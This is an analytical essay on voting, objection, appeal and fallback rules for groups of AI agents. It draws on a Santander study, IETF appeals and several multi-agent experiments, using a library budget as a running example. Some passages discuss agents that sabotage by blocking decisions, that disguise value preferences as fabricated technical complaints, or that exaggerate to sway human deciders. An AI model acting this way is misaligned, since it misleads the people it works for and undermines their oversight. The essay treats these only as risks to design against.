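Researchers at the bank Santander compared a rule that limits objections with three others in *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*. Six agents judged six designs for getting computers to agree when some of them malfunction or send false messages. Three agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three on GPT-4, both now old models. Each agent specialised in novelty, correctness of proofs, simplicity, resistance to attack, proof methods, or efficiency. All six designs had already passed a check on basic requirements, such as tolerating faults in just under a third of the computers.

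Each agent filled in a questionnaire about each design. "Yes" counted as 1, "partial" as 0.5 and "no" as 0, and the program combined the answers into a score from 0 to 1, with weights that depended on the agent's role. The agent also voted to accept or veto the design and listed any specific objections. These are the results:

| Rule | Designs accepted |
|---|---|
| Any veto rejects the design | 0 of 6 |
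| The average score must be at least 0.6 | 6 of 6 |
| A rule designed by the agents | 2 of 6 |
| The same rule after one revision | 3 of 6 |

Under the veto rule, agents objected to the proofs of efficient designs, the efficiency of designs with clear proofs, and the complexity of novel designs. Averaging had the opposite problem, since a design could pass with a score of zero from one agent if the other five scores averaged 0.72.

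After the veto rule rejected every proposal, the researchers asked the agents to design a rule that would accept more without reducing the decision to a single score. The agents' rule has five parts. In the formulas, s_m(p) is the score agent m gives proposal p.

1. Pareto filter. The program rejects p if there is another proposal q with s_m(q) ≥ s_m(p) for every agent and s_m(q) > s_m(p) for at least one.
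2. Regret limit. An agent's regret, R_m(p), is the highest score it gives any proposal minus s_m(p). The program rejects p if any agent's regret is greater than a limit, ρ.
3. Falling support requirement. In round t, an agent supports p if s_m(p) ≥ θ_t, and p needs at least κ_t supporters. The required score, the required number of supporters, or both fall in later rounds.
4. Valid objections only. An objection must identify a concrete technical defect that others can check. It blocks p until the objector withdraws it or acknowledges a rebuttal.
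5. Round limit. The program rejects p if it hasn't passed by round T_max.

The study doesn't report the values of ρ, θ, κ or T_max, so here is an example with invented ones. The library's agents give four budgets these scores:

| Budget | Hours agent | Repairs agent | Reserve agent | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.3 |
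| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.6 |

All four would pass a rule that required an average of at least 0.6. Under the agents' rule, the Pareto filter removes C, because B is better for the hours agent and no worse for the others. A regret limit of 0.35 removes A and D. If all three agents must give at least 0.65 in the first round, B fails, because only the hours agent gives it that much. If the requirement falls to 0.6 in the second round, B passes unless a valid objection remains unresolved.

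The regret limit has a weakness that the study didn't test. An agent can block every budget without stating an objection by adding a new budget that it strongly prefers. Suppose the repairs agent adds a fifth budget that spends everything on repairs and gives it a score of 1. The repairs agent's regret for B rises from 0.2 to 0.4, which is above the limit, so B fails. The new budget also fails because the other agents score it very low, so no budget passes.

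It is also unclear how much deliberation took place. Extra rounds could lower the support requirement or settle objections, but they couldn't raise an agent's score because the scores were fixed.

To revise the rule, the agents proposed new numerical settings but kept its five parts. A change needed approval from four of the six agents, and five approved. The revised rule accepted the same two designs as before and one more.

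### What the comparison can tell us

The contrast between zero and six shows that a voting rule can reverse the result when the judgments stay the same. It doesn't establish how often this happens, because each rule ran once on one set of designs, which the researchers had chosen to provoke disagreement. Zero out of six also isn't strong evidence that the agents vetoed often. If each agent had independently accepted 70% of the designs, all six agents would have accepted a given design only 12% of the time, and the chance that none of the six designs passed would have been 47%.

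The veto rule allowed no discussion or revision, while the agents' rule added discussion, filters, a lower support requirement and a test for objections all at once. We can't tell which of these allowed the two designs to pass, or whether the test disqualified any vetoes. Adding only that test to the veto rule would have answered this, as would reporting the reason for each rejection.

Accepting more designs doesn't show that the revised rule made better decisions, because the researchers had no independent ranking of the designs. They had also told the agents to make a rule that accepted at least one. If the third design was poor, the revision made the rule worse. The labels on the six designs also match the six agents' roles, so each agent may have been judging a design it had written.

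### Objections that rest on values

Requiring a checkable reason for a veto lets the other agents see what to fix, which a bare "no" does not. If the reserve agent writes that the reserve is only $1,500, the others can point out that it is $15,000. A saboteur has to keep finding defects that others can confirm, and each objection that fails the check is evidence against it.

But suppose the reserve agent writes, "I accept all your forecasts, and I still think the library should be more cautious." There is no technical defect here. The Santander rule would ignore this as an ungrounded preference, even though the managers included the agent precisely because it has that preference. (The agent could still block the budget through the regret limit, if its score was low enough.)

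The requirement also gives agents a reason to disguise value-based objections as technical complaints. Language models can produce plausible complaints about almost any document, and the Santander researchers list false claims about correctness among the risks of using models as judges. A strict test might therefore admit objections from agents that are good at finding faults and exclude those from agents that are honest about their values. The record would then not reliably show why the agents disagreed.

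Rough consensus has a related problem. Resnick can distinguish a serious flaw from a matter of taste because engineers share the goal of a network that works. When the hours and repairs agents reply that a larger reserve isn't worth the cost, they are applying their own priorities. If that reply is enough to answer the objection, two agents can always overrule the third, and rough consensus becomes majority rule with a requirement to give reasons. Resnick's opposition to trading objections also makes less sense here. Two engineers who agree to ignore each other's mistakes leave both mistakes in the standard, but if the reserve agent accepts Sunday opening in return for a larger reserve, both sides may get what matters most to them.

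A better test for groups with different values would be whether the proposal conflicts with something the agent was told to protect. "My instructions require at least $20,000, and this budget has $15,000" is a value-based objection, yet anyone with access to the instructions can check it. The managers would have to decide in advance which requirements justify a block. This would limit the agents' discretion but leave the choice of values with the people they work for.

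Penalties for failed objections need similar care. In Johnson's design, an agent loses reputation when the group rejects its dispute or when it votes against the final decision. This makes sense if agents that lose are usually wrong, but an agent with unusual values will also lose many votes. Its lower reputation then reduces its voting weight and can take away its right to file disputes.

### Who decides whether an objection is valid

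Someone has to apply the test, and these designs give the job to different people or agents:

| Rule | What a valid objection needs | Who judges it | What ends the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache, code changes | A technical justification | The chair, in one project's older rules | The objector withdraws |
| IETF | A technical issue the group hasn't answered | The chair, subject to appeal | The group answers it |
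| Santander | A checkable technical defect | Not specified | The objector withdraws or acknowledges a rebuttal |
| Johnson | A reason tag | The voters | No block, only a vote |

The older rules, in the Apache Software Foundation's *PMC Voting Procedures*, let the chair declare a veto invalid if its stated reason is invalid.

If the objector must agree that its objection has been answered, the rule works almost like ordinary unanimity. A saboteur would never agree, and neither would an honest agent that misunderstood the rebuttal. The Santander rule has this weakness, although a saboteur would first need a defect that passes the test. If the other agents judge the objection instead, they can declare it invalid for the same reason they wanted to outvote it, so the veto protects a minority only when the majority already agrees that the objection is valid.

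An outside judge avoids both problems if its task is narrow enough. It could check that the proposal contains what the agent objects to, that the agent's instructions include the value it cites, and that the two conflict. It wouldn't have to decide whether the value is worth protecting. These checks would be fairly easy in the library, where the managers wrote all three prompts. They would be harder for agents planning a family trip, because each relative may want to keep their own agent's instructions private.

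*BoardroomAI* (Manivannan, 2026) describes a system that leaves some of these decisions to a person. Its agents advise a human decision-maker, and every objection gets one of five labels: open, answered, accepted as a remaining concern, rejected with a stated basis, or deferred by the human. The software can't settle a conflict of values by averaging the agents' confidence, and only the human can defer a value judgment that the system treats as mandatory. The final record includes unresolved objections and what would change the recommendation.

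Manivannan's labels separate "answered" from "accepted as a remaining concern", a distinction that a vote count would not record. The experiments, all on artificial cases, tested whether the system could update the right parts of a decision after a person changed something. They did not test the objection rules.

A proper test would give agents known requirements and plant a saboteur and some misreadings, so that the researcher knew which objections were valid. It could then count the false objections each kind of judge let through and the valid ones it rejected, separately for objections about facts and about values. A judge that caught every saboteur but also rejected half of the value-based objections would produce fewer deadlocks, and the managers might never notice that those objections had been lost.

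## Appeals, new panels, outside deciders and lower thresholds

Even strict limits on objections allow some blocks. If the library's reserve agent can show that a budget violates the agent's written instructions, its block is valid under almost any test, and the library still has no budget. The managers then need another procedure. They could allow appeals, give the question to different agents, decide it themselves, or accept two votes out of three.

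### What an appeal needs

An appeal asks someone to review a decision, a block or a failure to decide under a further procedure. Its designer has to settle:

- who may appeal, which could be only the agents, or also their principals and the people affected;
- the grounds, such as a misread figure or an ignored objection;
- who reviews the appeal;
- the standard of review, meaning how wrong the result must be before the reviewer changes it;
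- the deadline for appealing;
- the final step, after which nobody can appeal again.

The reviewer also needs the right powers, and these depend on what the appeal is against:

| Appeal against | Example | Result if the appeal succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A decision | The reserve agent accepted a budget because it misread $1,500 as $15,000 | The budget is void |
| A block | The hours agent shows that the reserve agent refused because it misread $15,000 as $1,500 | The refusal no longer counts |
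| A failure to decide | The repairs agent complains that the roof is leaking and ten rounds have produced nothing | The reviewer picks a budget or sends the agents back with instructions |

Under a unanimity rule, a successful appeal against a decision leaves the group with no decision. Such an appeal protects an agent that accepted by mistake, but it can only add to deadlock. An appeal against a block can end a deadlock, although the reviewer then decides whether the veto stands. When the group has failed to decide, the reviewer has no decision to annul, so it must be able to choose a proposal or change the agents' bargaining conditions.

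### Appeals in the IETF

The IETF, whose chairs can declare rough consensus over an objection, has a procedure with all of these parts. Bradner (1996), in *Internet Standards Process*, sets it out in section 6.5 of a document usually known as RFC 2026. Anyone may dispute a working group's recommendation, including people outside the group. They can argue that the group didn't adequately consider their views, or that it made a technical mistake that seriously endangers its work. The dispute can go through four stages:

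1. The person discusses it with the working group's chair, who may involve the rest of the group.
2. If that fails, the Area Director, who oversees the groups in that field, tries to resolve it.
3. Either side can then appeal to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), to which the Area Directors belong.
4. The last stage is the Internet Architecture Board (IAB). Its ruling is final on technical merit and on whether everyone followed the procedures.

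Only someone who claims that the procedures themselves are unfair can appeal further, to the trustees of the Internet Society. People have two months to appeal after a decision becomes public. Reviewers have no fixed deadline, because genuine agreement takes priority over speed. In a later statement, the IESG (2025) requires every appeal to name the action it challenges, the grounds and the remedy it wants. Reviewers can refuse to process an appeal that breaks the rules on content or format, but the appellant can appeal that refusal.

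On appeal, the IAB can annul an IESG decision but can't make a new one in the IESG's place. Bradner describes a "variance" for cases where the procedures lead to a deadlock over a particular standard. After at least four weeks of public comment, the IESG can waive some of the usual requirements. It can't waive the requirement for consensus, so a variance doesn't help a group that can't agree.

A recent dispute took more than a year to go through these stages. In April 2025, the chairs of the group responsible for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, declared rough consensus to adopt a draft on exchanging encryption keys. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein complained the same day. The IESG's *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025) recounts what followed. The chairs replied within three days. In June, the responsible Area Director declined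 to process a complaint from Bernstein, partly because Bernstein had rejected in it rights that contributors must grant the IETF. On 1 October, the IESG denied Bernstein's appeal without ruling on whether the group had reached consensus, and gave him 14 days to refile with the Area Directors.

Bernstein appealed to the IESG again. On 31 October, the IESG (2025) declined to revisit points it had already answered, but it recognised that nobody had settled whether the chairs were right to declare consensus. It referred that question to the same Area Director, who agreed with the chairs. The IAB later denied an appeal dated 24 April 2026. A mailing-list message, *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, quotes the IAB as saying that it did not find that the chairs had exceeded their discretion. This standard is deferential, since the IAB could deny the appeal even if it would have judged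 the consensus differently.

Section 6.5 has no rule that suspends a decision during an appeal, and the working group was still discussing the draft when the IAB explained its ruling. If appeals suspended decisions, an outvoted agent could regain a veto for as long as it could keep appealing. For AI agents, it may make sense to suspend only actions that are hard to reverse, such as signing a contract or deleting data.

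### Appeals in experiments with AI agents

No one has measured how appeals affect deadlock among AI agents. The closest experiments simulate courts in which a judge decides alone, so deadlock cannot arise.

Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Multi-Agent Empowered Legal Judgment Prediction*, built a system that predicts the outcomes of Chinese criminal cases and lets an agent appeal. After a chief judge agent gives a judgment, a defendant agent can accept it or object. An objection counts if it differs enough from the judgment and the case file supports it. A lawyer agent turns the objections into a brief, which the system scores like this:

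Val(A) = average over all arguments of [θ × factual validity + (1 − θ) × legal validity]

If Val(A) reaches a threshold ε, the system repeats its fact-finding and legal research, and the chief judge gives a final judgment. Otherwise, the original judgment stands.

Because the scores are averaged, adding a weak argument can make a successful appeal fail. If ε is 0.7 and the defendant's only argument scores 0.9, the appeal succeeds. If the lawyer adds an argument that scores 0.3, the average falls to 0.6 and the appeal fails, even though the first argument is as good as before. A reviewer that scored each argument separately would avoid this.

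On 7,050 test cases, the system running on GPT-4o identified the right charges 88.2% of the time, compared with 77.3% without collaboration between agents. Kang and colleagues removed all the collaboration at once, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the appeal.

In other simulations, agents take part in appeals but don't decide whether to bring them. *LegalWorld* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) simulates civil disputes from the first meeting with a lawyer to the second trial, using 75,309 real Chinese cases that all went to appeal. The program takes the identity of the appealing party from the real case record. *AppellateGen* (2026) tests how well AI systems write appeal judgments, using 7,351 pairs of first and second judgments. It reports that Chinese courts reversed about 10–11% of appealed cases from 2021 to 2023, so most appeals failed even though the reviewer had full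 power to change the result.

An experiment on deadlock could randomly assign groups that failed to agree to an appeal, more rounds of ordinary discussion, or neither. The extra rounds would have to use about as much computation as the appeal, since otherwise any advantage of the appeal might come from the additional computation.

### Sending the question to a new panel

Instead of asking a reviewer to correct the group, a program can replace the group. Pokharel, Dantu and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Unanimous Consensus Through Multi-Agent Deliberation*, propose this for a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain together. The protocol works as follows:

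1. Each agent answers the question separately, and the program shares the answers with every agent.
2. Over a fixed number of turns, each agent reads the previous answers and revises its own.
3. If all the agents agree in time, the program adds the whole discussion to the blockchain.
4. If they don't, it declares the deliberation hung, adds an empty block and puts the question on a list of hung problems.
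5. The question can come back only with a different set of agents.

The last rule is weaker than it sounds, because replacing one agent out of five already makes a different set.

Pokharel and colleagues tested the discussion but not the new panel. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the share of agents with the right answer rose steadily over the rounds. With a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, it levelled off or fell. They attribute the difference to size, although Llama 2 is also an older generation. They also measured how long the larger model took to reach unanimity on school mathematics problems, in minutes and seconds:

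| Agents | Two turns | Three turns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2:33 | 2:51 |
| 4 | 3:08 | 4:17 |
| 5 | 4:42 | 5:32 |

Writing the answers took 69–75% of this time, and a new panel would have to repeat all of it. An extra turn for the existing panel added 18 to 69 seconds, so it seems sensible to try another turn while answers are still changing and to call a new panel once they have stopped.

A new panel helps most if the first one happened to include an agent that would never accept. In the earlier example, 46% of 12-agent groups contained at least one such agent. If the program draws a second group independently, the chance that both contain one is 21%. But the library's reserve agent refuses because of its instructions, so a new reserve agent with the same instructions will refuse too. A panel without a reserve agent might agree quickly only because no agent on it argues for caution.

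Repeated panels also turn some failures to decide into wrong decisions. Suppose each panel reaches the right answer 45% of the time, reaches a wrong answer 5% of the time, and hangs otherwise. If the program keeps calling new panels until one agrees, 10% of questions end with a wrong answer, compared with 5% with a single panel. The real figure would probably be higher, since the questions that hang a panel tend to be harder.

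Pokharel and colleagues don't require unanimity on questions about priorities, which are the closest to disagreements about values. Each agent lists the policies it supports, and the group adopts every policy that a large enough share of agents listed. With five agents and a required share of 80%, four supporters are enough to pass a policy, so the fifth agent can't block it. Their new panels are therefore mainly useful for questions with one right answer.

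### Mediators, arbiters and human committees

A deadlocked group can also keep its members and bring in an outsider. Anbang Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, proposes an escalation procedure for agents that represent different parts of a business, such as finance, compliance and engineering. The agents divide a job into tasks and must agree on who does each one, with what access and what penalties for failure. If they don't agree within a time limit, a mediator agent reframes the disputed terms and asks for new bids. If that fails, a committee of people can issue a binding instruction, overrule particular terms or cancel the job.

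Ruan illustrates this proposal with a hypothetical case about international payments but does not test it. Putting the mediator first is reasonable, because a mediator takes little effort to use and may find a deal that the agents missed, as the experiments with rewritten proposals suggest. People then have to settle only the remaining disagreements. Letting the committee overrule single terms is also better than letting it rewrite the whole agreement, because the agents keep what they have already settled.

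A human committee needs authority over everyone involved, so the relatives planning a family trip would have to name an arbiter in advance. The software in Qian and colleagues' protocol enforces such an arrangement by rejecting anyone else's attempt to declare a conflict resolved once it has gone to the arbiter.

If nobody resolves the conflict in time, the software freezes the disputed part of the work. The agents can't change the hotel booking they disagree about, but they can still buy train tickets. The freeze keeps one deadlock from stopping everything, but it favours any agent that is happy with the existing booking.

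Agents can go to a mediator without first trying to negotiate. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026) describes direct negotiation, a mediator and a fixed procedure as alternative ways for agents to settle competing demands on a power grid. When the grid needs a decision within seconds, agents may not have time to try them in turn.

### Lowering the threshold at the turn limit

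The simplest remedy is to seek unanimity but accept a smaller majority if the agents don't reach it. *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used such a rule in debates about Japanese law. In one example, a person under guardianship buys daily necessities without the guardian's consent, and the agents must decide whether the guardian can cancel the purchase. Under the statute, the guardian cannot. Three agents with different expert personas discussed each question and had to agree unanimously, but if they reached the turn limit, a supermajority of more than 66% was enough.

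With three agents and two possible answers, at least two agents always agree, so this fallback always produces a decision if every agent answers. A holdout can only prolong the discussion until it reaches the limit.

These are the average scores on three years of questions:

| Model | Single agent | Unanimity, then supermajority | Ranked voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
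| Qwen3-32B | 89.2% | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that seeking consensus suits the larger models and voting suits the smaller ones, which tend to adopt one another's mistakes. The scores combine debates that ended unanimously with those that needed the fallback, so it isn't possible to tell from them whether the lower threshold itself helped.

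In a further test with Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell as the number of rounds before the vote rose from one to five. This is a reason to set a low limit on rounds, although the test used ranked voting and legal questions with right answers, not disputes over priorities.

Each of these procedures changes a different part of the deliberation:

| Procedure | What it changes | When it is most likely to help |
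|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Information and the wording of proposals | The agents have overlooked a deal they could all accept |
| New panel | Membership | An agent malfunctioned or was unusually stubborn |
| Appeal | The decider, within the standard of review | A block or a decision depends on an error that others can check |
| Human committee or arbiter | The decider | Values conflict, and the decider has authority over everyone |
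| Supermajority at the limit | The threshold | There are few holdouts, and overruling them does little harm |

The agents' rule in the Santander study gradually lowers the threshold, while the program used by Kaesberg and colleagues returns one agent's answer when the rounds run out, making that agent the decider.

### How a known fallback changes the bargaining before it

Agents that know the fallback can take it into account from the first round. Suppose the library's agents have ten rounds to agree unanimously, after which two votes out of three are enough. The hours and repairs agents both support a budget with $60,000 for hours, $30,000 for repairs and $10,000 in reserve. They can refuse every change and adopt their budget after the tenth round, so the reserve agent can only delay it.

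That power can gain the reserve agent only as much as the others would give up to avoid delay. Suppose each round of delay is as bad for the hours and repairs agents as losing $200 from their own parts of the budget. With ten rounds left, each would give up as much as $2,000 to finish at once, so the reserve agent might get $14,000. With two rounds left, it could get no more than $10,800. If delay doesn't harm the others, they have no reason to offer it anything.

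A reserve agent with flexible instructions should therefore bargain early. One whose instructions require $20,000 can't accept any of these offers, so it will probably refuse for ten rounds and then lose the vote. This kind of fallback gives the least help to the agents with the firmest values, which a unanimity rule protects best.

The majority can wait safely only if it stays together. The reserve agent could offer the hours agent a budget with $65,000 for hours, $15,000 for repairs and $20,000 in reserve. Both would prefer it to the original budget, and the repairs agent would then be in the minority. Each agent knows that two votes will be enough, so it may look for one partner instead of a budget that suits everyone. Similarly, Miller and Vanberg's players often offered one person nothing under majority rule.

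Other fallbacks reward different agents for waiting:

| If there is no agreement after ten rounds | Who gains by waiting |
|---|---|
| Two votes out of three decide | Any two agents that already agree |
| Last year's budget continues | Agents that like last year's budget |
| The managers decide | Agents that expect the managers to side with them |
| A new panel decides | Agents that expect the new panel to be friendlier |

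If the fallback is last year's budget, a reserve agent that likes that budget can wait for the others to concede. The voting rule for the first ten rounds is the same in every case, so the fallback can determine who has the stronger position.

Uncertainty about the fallback can prevent a deal that everyone would otherwise prefer. Suppose the managers will decide if the agents can't agree, and the agents think they will choose a reserve of either $10,000 or $20,000. The reserve agent thinks the two are equally likely, so it expects $15,000 and refuses anything lower. The other agents think the chance of $20,000 is only 20%, so they expect $12,000 and won't offer more. If waiting does no harm, the question goes to the managers even though no agent has misunderstood anything. The managers could prevent this by saying in advance how they would decide.

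Agents may also exaggerate if they expect the managers to split the difference. The managers could discourage this by promising to adopt one agent's final proposal unchanged, since an extreme proposal would then probably lose.

All of this follows from the rules and assumes that the agents look ahead, which language models may not do. In the project games by Sarker and colleagues, hard bargainers almost never noticed when their own votes had become decisive, even though that is easier to see than the effect of a vote ten rounds away. The prompt also has to mention the fallback for the agents to anticipate it. Researchers could test the fallback's effect by running the same disputes with the same cap and telling different groups about different fallbacks. If the fallback matters, offers should differ between groups as early as the first rounds, before any fallback has taken effect.

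### Repeated appeals

Writing an appeal takes much less effort than answering one, especially for a language model. *Requiring Support for Appealing to the IESG and IAB* (Eggert, 2026) notes complaints that appeals burden reviewers and that people have used them to stall the IETF's work. The proposal, which the IETF has not adopted, would require three experienced participants to support an appeal before it reached the IESG or the IAB. They would vouch only that the appeal deserved a hearing. Nobody could support appeals by the same person twice within a year, and an appeal that moved from the IESG to the IAB would need new supporters.

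This would not transfer well to AI agents. A developer could create three supporters by copying the appellant, so the supporters would have to answer to different principals. And in a group of three, an agent outvoted two to one could never find even two supporters. A small group could instead limit each agent to one appeal per decision and accept another only if it contained new information. The IESG did something similar when it declined to answer Bernstein's repeated points.

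### Reviewers that share the panel's biases

A reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the agents it reviews. Suppose a panel and a reviewer are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the reviewer is right in 80% of the cases the panel gets wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the average that Kohli found between models judging pairs of sentences, the reviewer is right in about 49% of those cases. The reviewer in the system by Kang and colleagues may be even less independent, because the same chief judge agent gives both judgments.

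Shared leanings are harder to detect when the dispute is about values. In Sela's housing debates, evaluators that all ran on one model nearly always chose public housing. A reviewer running on that model would probably have agreed, and its approval would have looked like independent support. A different model would be a better reviewer, and a person may be better still if the question is whose priorities should prevail.

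### The load on human deciders

Human reviewers are also the scarcest. A system that makes 10,000 group decisions a day and deadlocks on 2% of them would send 200 cases a day to its human committee. At five minutes each, that is almost 17 hours of work, and five minutes is little time to understand a dispute that several agents have argued over for ten rounds. An overloaded committee may start approving whatever the mediator recommends, which would make the mediator the real decider.

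The committee could save time by asking for a short statement of the disputed terms, each agent's final proposal and the instruction behind each refusal. It could also turn its answers into rules. If the library's managers decide that the reserve may fall to $15,000 in a year with urgent repairs, they can add this to all three prompts, and the agents won't have to bring them the same dispute next year.
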